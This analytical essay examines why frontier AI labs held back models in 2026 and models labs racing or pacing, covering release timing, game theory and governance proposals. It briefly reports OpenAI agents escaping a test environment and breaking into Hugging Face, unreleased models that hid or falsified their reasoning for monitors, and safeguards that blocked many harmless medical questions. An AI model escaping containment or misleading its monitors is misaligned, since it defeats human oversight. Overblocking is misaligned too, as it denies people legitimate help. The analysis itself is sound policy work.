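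Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which had the same class of abilities but passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had by then kept abilities of this kind from the public for at least 15 weeks, counting the period of internal use. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place".

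The form of the release fits this explanation well. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched a second version, Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic was still dividing its customers this way in November. Its page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says security teams can apply for advanced hacking abilities on a list of models that includes Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because Sonnet 5.5 is a smaller model, the cost of serving a large one can't be the reason for restricting it.

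The safeguards also annoyed paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had changed them so that they would interfere with medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often. That the safeguards originally blocked so many harmless questions suggests Anthropic's worry about misuse was sincere, since a company that was only pretending would have had little reason to block them.

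*Too dangerous or just too expensive?*, a sceptical unsigned commentary, suggests that computing costs and a lack of capacity may explain the restriction at least as well as danger does. Anthropic had reportedly called the model very expensive to serve. In April it charged its partners $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times its November price for Fable 5.1. Around the time of the Fable 5 launch, it raised the weekly limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, by 50 per cent until mid-July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A company very short of chips wouldn't raise those limits, so more computing capacity may have become available at about the same time as the safeguards.

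Both a shortage of chips and the lack of safeguards could explain the release date, and outsiders can't say how much each contributed. Anthropic would still have needed the safeguards even if it had had plenty of chips in April. With the safeguards ready by then, it might still have waited for chips, or set a high price and strict limits as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Cost is a good reason for a small launch, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose companies that maintain important software or why it treats hacking differently from other work.

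Preventing imitation was probably a smaller reason for the delay. Fable 5 redirects some requests that look like distillation attempts to the weaker model, along with requests about hacking and biology. But Anthropic could have used that defence without delaying the release, and the release gave copiers much more to work with than Project Glasswing had.

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic was holding Mythos in reserve to answer a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and called it its smartest model yet. That would have been the time to respond with Mythos, but Anthropic waited more than six weeks. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said the model beat those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark it reported, so the company had not lost its lead by waiting.

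Investors may have influenced the end of the delay more than rivals did. Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale on 1 June, eight days before the launch. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company publicly said on 29 May that it planned to make similar models widely available. This was before the filing, but Anthropic would have known by then that it was about to file.

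At the two-lab example's $1.5 billion a month, waiting nine weeks would have cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion. Its accounts show no obvious loss on that scale. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, although Mythos was off the market for over two-thirds of it. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, or Anthropic might not have been able to serve many more customers. Either way, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic willingly gave up revenue than the $3.1 billion figure suggests.

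### Government review

NDTV reported that Anthropic had privately warned the US government about Mythos before announcing it. The announcement then pushed the Trump administration into what Axios called an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

Government review probably does not explain why the finished model was held back in this case. The government's strictest known intervention, the Commerce Department's order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came three days after the release. If officials had reviewed and cleared the model in the spring, they probably would not have restricted it the same week it came out. As late as July, the United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The administration was still working out what they should be, so Anthropic had no official test to pass in April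 or May.

The government may still have had some influence. Anthropic worked with the government on the release of Mythos 5 and said in May that it would expand Project Glasswing with the American and allied governments. A company in such talks may delay a launch to stay on good terms, even without a formal review.

The June restrictions are easier to judge because they limited two competitors to a short list of approved customers at the same time. One would expect this pattern from government control, and neither serving costs nor a competitive reserve would produce it.

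This also makes it harder to infer labs' motives from release dates after June 2026. A lab that fears a sudden restriction has a reason to launch quickly, before officials act, and a reason to wait until it knows the rules, so the same fear could explain either an early or a late release.

### Whether labs release models in answer to rivals

Labs often launch models close together. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos at the start of September 2026, just as OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was coming. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Fable 5.2 came out. This timing can make it look as if the labs held finished models in reserve and released them in response to each other.

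But labs release so many models that most launches will land near a rival's by accident. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, counted more than twenty from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek between January and mid-May 2026. If each lab made a quarter of them, any one lab's rivals together launched a model about every nine days. With launches at random times, the chance that a rival's would come within a week of any given launch is

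1 − e^(−7/9) ≈ 54%,

and within two weeks it is about 79 per cent. Nobody needs a theory of reserves to explain something that happens by chance more than half the time.

Many of those twenty models were minor. The changes of leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index are a better test, because only the strongest models count. OpenAI passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 23 days in December 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 14 days the following March. If OpenAI launched a leading model every two months regardless of Google's schedule, it would have about a 38 per cent chance of launching one within 23 days, a 23 per cent chance of launching one within 14, and a one in eleven chance of doing both. This suggests that OpenAI took Google's schedule into account, but these two cases are on the list because OpenAI was quick, so chance alone would produce something like them more often than one time in eleven.

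The first of them does look like a response. After Gemini 3 Pro came out, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 arrived soon afterwards. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for launching it that week. Even if the code red did bring the date forward, OpenAI wasn't holding back a finished model if it had to reorganise its staff to finish one.

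A similar case occurred in the summer of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol dated 26 June, 17 days after Fable 5 came out. OpenAI must have nearly finished the model by the time Fable 5 was released. This timing is consistent with OpenAI holding a model in reserve, but also with the two labs working at the same pace.

Launches can also coincide because they share a cause. In September both companies were preparing to sell shares and wanted to impress the same investors. New chips also tend to reach several labs in the same season. One would need to know when a model was ready to sell to tell whether a lab held it back or the timing was a coincidence, and labs hardly ever publish that date.

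### The models held back in late 2026

In the summer of 2026 some OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused training, and Gizmodo reported that it was pausing development of the unreleased Astra to put stricter security controls in place. This is good evidence of unfinished safety work, because the pause affected development and not just sales, and a lab building up a reserve would have kept training. When OpenAI announced Astra's release on 1 September, it said it would at first offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to trusted testers, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

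Anthropic's August risk report described Model 2, an internal system that staff used heavily for programming and generating data, and that the company had no plan to release. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026) presents Model 2 as a secret weapon, but the scores it repeats from a social-media user put the model only 1.5 points above Mythos 5. Model 2 was better in some areas and worse in others. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered Model 2 a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been. Launching a model requires new safety tests and documentation, and customers have to switch, so a company may reasonably decide that a 1.5-point gain isn't worth the trouble.

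The models from September and November are much further ahead. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer believe the best internal models can be released safely. The models have been hard to contain in tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees have argued about whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether, and some want to stop training them.

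Worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so Mills's sources may not represent the staff as a whole. Their account also doesn't quite match what the companies do. Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic now uses the strongest of the three unreleased models internally. If the main fear is that the model can't be controlled, withholding it from customers while running it on the company's own systems deals with only part of the danger.

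Anthropic has taken some steps that do fit this fear. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights from theft. He has also suggested that after training a new model, a lab should wait some days before using it for AI research. The delay slows development and the wait would slow internal use, but neither has much to do with keeping a product from customers.

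Keeping a model for internal use is consistent with wanting to protect a research advantage, which AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* considers a strong reason for secrecy. In August, Anthropic said that AI had clearly accelerated its research, though by less than a factor of two. But the company would also keep its best model internal if it were still testing the model for safety, so we can't tell from internal use alone which reason applies.

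November was the best test so far of whether labs use finished models as competitive reserves. GPT-6.2 Astra caught up with Fable 5.2 that month, when Anthropic had two stronger models, and by 4 December Anthropic had released neither. A lab with a usable reserve might have been expected to release it once a rival caught up. Perhaps Anthropic wasn't worried, since by its own measure it still led by three points.

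Gwern's defenders could reply that the reserves are meant for use against a challenger, not the other leader. And in late 2026 both leaders in effect revealed what they had. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that publishing OpenAI's measurements "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", and Anthropic responded by publishing its own two weeks later.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they held back finished models to help set common limits on AI development, which is at least as plausible as keeping them in reserve against challengers. There is also no sign of the rest of that scenario. The two labs were cutting prices to win each other's customers rather than enjoying comfortable margins, and neither is known to have released a finished model to drive back Meta or SpaceXAI. The existence of the held-back models might still discourage a challenger, but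 that would be a side effect and not the reason for keeping them.

Some of Mills's sources expect the best models to stay inside the labs for good, with outsiders benefiting through products for science, mathematics or business. Holding a model back would then cost a lab much less, because it could still sell what the model produced. It could charge a pharmaceutical company for a promising molecule, for example, without giving anyone access to the model that designed it. Criminals couldn't misuse the model, rivals would have very little to distil, and a few hundred valuable answers would need far fewer chips than millions of conversations. Almost every motive in the table would then favour keeping the model internal, so it would be even harder to tell which of them a lab was acting on.

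## Whether shared danger gives labs a reason to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The exchange opens Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), one of several recent attempts to work out when labs that fear the same catastrophe would slow down.

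A small danger can change the two-lab example a great deal. Suppose each lab is worth $1 trillion to its owners, and any leap carries a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both labs. Each then loses $2 billion on average if either of them leaps. A second leap to the same level adds no further danger. With a four-month lead, the results in billions of dollars are:

| | Y stays put | Y leaps |
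|---|---|---|
| X stays put | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| X leaps | −1, −10 | −7, −7 |

Shared danger turns the game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A lab that leaps alone now loses $1 billion, so neither lab wants to go first. But if one lab leaps, the danger exists whatever the other does, and the other loses less by leaping too. Each lab therefore does better to leap if it thinks the chance of its rival leaping is above one in four.

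Each lab also counts only its own trillion dollars. A catastrophe that destroyed both companies would probably do enormous harm to everyone else, and the table does not include that harm.

### A race to cut corners

The best-known model of this problem is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses once how careful to be, from 0 to 1, and more care slows it down. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus care, wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its level of care. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the teams would hate to lose to each other.

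Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead in skill by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can accept defeat and expect s × (1 − e). To win instead, it has to cut its own care to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. It accepts defeat only if

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its level of care at Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity, or takes full care if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its level of care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. At that level of enmity, there is no danger if the lead is 0.5 or more.

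So a lab with a secure lead can take more care, and a close race is the most dangerous kind. That is a reason for a cautious lab not to keep pace with the leading labs, unless its rivals would mind losing to it much less than losing to anyone else.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams cut more corners when they know more about one another's abilities. This result depends on each team choosing only once. A team that can't respond to its rivals later can use information only to work out how careless it has to be to win. Real labs can change their speed when they see what a rival is doing, so information can help them hold back.

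### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. While either is above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

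Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a proportion α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit by a smaller proportion β, so both firms earn more if they advance equally.

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, both advance at speed g and profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any danger. With a discount rate of r, this is worth

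1 / (r − g(α − β))

times current yearly profit. If they both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but may end at any time. The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is with the real, changing danger. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate does, so racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ_eff).

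Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ_eff.

The discount rate cancels out, leaving

λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, profits grow by 10 per cent a year if the firms race and by 5 per cent if they pace. The firms should therefore pace if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.05, or about a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

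But a firm can prefer that both pace and still race because its rival does. If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows down gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress goes on hurting it. Racing for ever is therefore stable until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, this limit is 15 per cent a year:

| Effective hazard of racing | What the firms can settle into |
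|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

Between 5 and 15 per cent, both firms are better off pacing but may still end up racing out of fear. They can deter each other from speeding up if each paces as long as the other does and threatens to race for ever otherwise.

A leader can start the pacing by slowing down until its rival catches up, but only if the rival will then pace too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by first letting the rival catch up. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race. Firms that are already far above the threshold also do better by racing, because pacing would mean waiting too long for safety to catch up.

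All this assumes that the firms agree about the danger. If one lab puts it at 10 per cent a year and another at 2 per cent, the second would rather race even if it trusted the first completely. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about their profits. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, labs that also cared about harm to others would find it easier to pace.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

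The threat to race works only if a firm notices that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a case in which each firm's new models stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead because both firms then race at the same speed.

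How quickly rivals must discover cheating for pacing to last depends on the danger. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 15 per cent and a constant hazard of 5.5 per cent above the threshold, their formula gives a limit of about six months. If rivals take longer than that, a firm gains by cheating. At a hazard of 8 per cent, the limit is about three years, because the race that cheating starts is more dangerous for the cheat. If the hazard is below 5 per cent, no amount of openness helps, because the firms don't want to pace in the first place.

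In this version, a hidden model poses no danger until the firm deploys it. That probably overstates the temptation to cheat, because a lab's internal models can do harm too. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in 2026.

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh wrote two months earlier, instead assumes that only developing new technology is dangerous and that a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of continuing outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. Neither has to fear stopping at that point, because the other will see it and stop too.

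The point at which firms stop can still come very late. Suppose a firm earns more as its technology improves and also wins a larger share of the market by being ahead. Under the formulas in *Racing to Ruin* and one of its sets of illustrative numbers, the firms can continue for about 3.5 units of time, by which point the chance of disaster is 78 per cent. If market share didn't depend on technology, they would stop after 1.0 units, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. So competition for customers can lead two rational, fully informed firms to take far more risk.

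If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may never stop, and disaster is then certain. Faster news usually helps, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Neither firm stops if each thinks it likely enough that its rival is the kind that would never stop, even when both are sensible.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much slower three labs would go in a hypothetical race if the same rule bound them all. The race starts with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe,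 a lab that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but with no reward for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

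The labs still do some research at a research share of 0.06 per cent. Computing doubles every six months in this scenario, so after 69 months they have almost 3,000 times as much as they had at the start.

Racing labs go faster for two reasons. Gan measures both by asking how much danger a further month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the answer is just the discount rate, r, of 0.25 per cent a month. For each of N racing labs, it is

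N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

The N × r term reflects the shared hazard. Each of the three labs bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. For this reason alone, a delay must remove 0.75 per cent a month of danger to seem worthwhile to a lab, three times what the labs would require if they decided together. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points when κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, for a total of 8.25 per cent a month. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much benefit from a delay as the three labs would require together.

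Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule would achieve. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then lowers it by only another 27 points. The two effects multiply each other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the risk.

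One lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 points to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule. That would still be valuable, but the lab's rivals would finish about four years earlier, and by Gan's formula the lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in eighty.

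The direction of these results is more believable than their size, since the numbers describe a scenario and aren't a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 50 per cent research share is an assumption, and Gan chose a value of κ that would make racing labs spend that much. The contest looks so powerful partly because it has to explain why labs would race that hard despite a 75 per cent chance of ruin. When Gan lowers that chance to 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, and the hazard effect explains slightly more of the difference than the contest does.

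Gan also finds that more labs make the race faster. With two labs, the race takes 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With four, it takes less than 15 months and the chance is 81 per cent. bhauth argues that another good lab slows the leaders down, but that argument assumes that the labs divide a fixed amount of money, whereas in Gan's scenario each new lab brings its own computing power.

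If every lab published its capability research immediately, the labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule, since nobody could get ahead. Real labs have instead been defending their models against distillation. This protects their income, but it also makes a lead last longer, which in this scenario gives each lab more reason to race.

### The cost that these models leave out

The expense of each leap is supposed to be a main reason for labs to hold back, but neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Gan includes it. Development costs nothing in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers. In Gan's model, labs divert computing from customers to research, but Gan doesn't count what those customers would have paid, so research is free there too.

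Adding training costs to the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes pacing more attractive. Suppose racing costs a firm 40 per cent of its profit and pacing at half speed costs 20 per cent. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and the growth rates used above, pacing is worth 0.8/0.10, or 8 years of current profit. Racing is worth 0.6/(0.05 + λ_eff), where λ_eff is the hazard, so firms prefer pacing once the hazard is above 2.5 per cent a year, half the level needed without training costs. If racing costs 70 per cent of profit and pacing costs 35 per cent, they prefer pacing even when there is no danger.

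The limit above which permanent racing breaks down also falls from 15 to 10 per cent. But labs could still race out of fear between 2.5 and 10 per cent, because costs make them want an agreement more without making them trust each other.

High costs also give a lab a reason to slow down only if slowing down would avoid them. Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing in its $895 billion of contracts. It could use much of that computing to serve customers instead of doing research, but only if there is enough demand, which slower progress might reduce. A lab whose bills are rising needs its revenue to rise too. If slower growth could bankrupt it within two years, it has little reason to care about profits in ten years, and Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience favours racing. An agreement to slow down would therefore save labs much more money if they made it before signing their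 data-centre contracts.

### What the proposals of 2026 would change

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh's summary, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. Judging by the models, those tools could make restraint possible if they let labs see one another's progress sooner, but only for labs that already think the danger is serious.

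Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a plan. He gave two reasons for it: AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. The plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
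3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. Anthropic committed to the first step by itself, but evaluators slow labs down only if they have a limit to check. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give "even an extra year or two". In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 47 per cent if all the labs delay by a year, so a delay of that length could matter a great deal if the labs used it well.

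The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, contains no such delay. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. In Gan's scenario, even if the accord led every lab to use 25 per cent of its computing for safety, the labs would put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent.

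Fudenberg and Koh's model is a little more encouraging. If audits helped safety research advance faster, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms would want to pace once the hazard reached 2 per cent instead of 5. The result differs from Gan's because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reward each other's restraint, whereas Gan's labs choose a research share once and stick to it.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Other rules would stop labs from training or deploying models that lacked matching gains in safety. Anthropic would start by voluntarily waiting 14 days.

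In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the voluntary 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 12 weeks, while six of the proposed law's 90-day waits would delay it by almost 18 months, which is close to what Amodei said he wanted. The law is therefore far more serious than the voluntary step. A lab that waited 90 days by itself, however, could lose most of a four-month lead each time, which is a good reason to want a law.

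Amodei admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks a leading company can also push others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic encourages both a race to advance AI and a race to improve safety, which is a bad bargain if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also pointed out that, as Amodei concedes, a lab can set an example from second place.

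### Measuring capability and checking compliance

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal is close to Fudenberg and Koh's moving threshold and, unlike the accord, would restrict capability directly. But it needs a measure of capability that every lab accepts.

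OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity on that word is 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, gives a single number and works on a model fresh from pre-training, so a lab could find out early that it was approaching a limit.

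Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last point is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous. A lab could also omit some of the kinds of text used in the test from pre-training and teach them to the model later.

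A bad measure also weakens the threat that keeps labs in an agreement. If a lab can gain three months on its rivals without its score changing, those rivals are as badly off as if it had hidden its model. If the scores are noisy, a lab may wrongly think its rival has cheated and start a race. Several measures together would be harder to game but would give labs more to argue about.

A limit on research computing, like Gan's common rule, would avoid some of these problems but would require closer inspection of labs. The same chips can train a new model, test its safety or answer customers' questions, so someone would have to check what the chips were running.

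Amodei's embedded evaluators, which he compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, could reveal a lab's progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh also mention using evaluators this way. Labs may fear giving away secrets, which is why Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report. But an evaluator could tell rivals whether a lab is within the agreed limit without revealing how it made its progress, provided the rivals trust the evaluator.

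### Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

Competitors that agree to delay better products may be breaking the law. American antitrust law bans some agreements outright, such as price-fixing. Courts judge others under the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition. Good intentions aren't a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe work.

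Gan notes that official guidance already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to work on common standards, and thinks that rules on safety and the pace of research differ from agreements about prices or output. But a promise to delay a better model by six months looks much like a limit on output. Even the accord's regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. A law that set the limit would largely avoid the problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

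Critics suspect that the labs want more than safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and explains how to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everybody to slow down. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that Anthropic's earlier proposals would bring accusations that it was trying to lock in its dominance.

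Labs' profits can't show whether the critics are right, because a sincere safety agreement and a cartel can have the same effect on profits. In the original two-lab example with a four-month lead, both labs leap and each ends up $5 billion worse off. An agreement to stay put would save each lab $5 billion even if AI were perfectly safe, and customers would have to do without the better models.

The terms of an agreement are better evidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when firms pace, the leader waits while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. A limit on frontier models alone would similarly let smaller labs catch up, and the leaders would lose their advantage and have to compete on price. Parekh reports that Amodei's proposed laws would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A rule that also slowed the followers, or allowed the labs to discuss prices, would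 be much harder to defend.

Amodei has also said, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI laws shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Anthropic could still benefit from the rest of the plan, since mandatory tests and audits cost a small company near the frontier a larger share of its revenue.

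Hoffman (2026) doubts that the labs could form a cartel, because Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to join one and technology executives are too competitive (*An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*). If that is right, a voluntary limit on speed would probably fail for the same reasons. Meta signed the White House accord, but the accord doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Foreign rivals

A limit that bound every American lab still wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If American labs halved their speed and Chinese labs didn't slow down, the gap would close by half a month every month, and a lead of six to twelve months would be gone in one to two years. The frontier would advance half as much as usual during that time, so the American labs would have delayed it by six to twelve months, the same length as the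 lead they lost.

That falls short of Amodei's "year or two" unless the lead is at the top of his range or something else slows the Chinese labs. The American slowdown itself might slow them. Labs that learn from American models by distillation would have less to copy, and they would have to pay for more of the research themselves as they neared the frontier. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would raise the cost of catching up.

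He still rejects stopping altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, the two countries could restrain each other once neither was ahead, provided both feared the danger enough and each could see what the other was building. So far they have agreed on much less. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which might help in an emergency but wouldn't show either side how fast the other was advancing.
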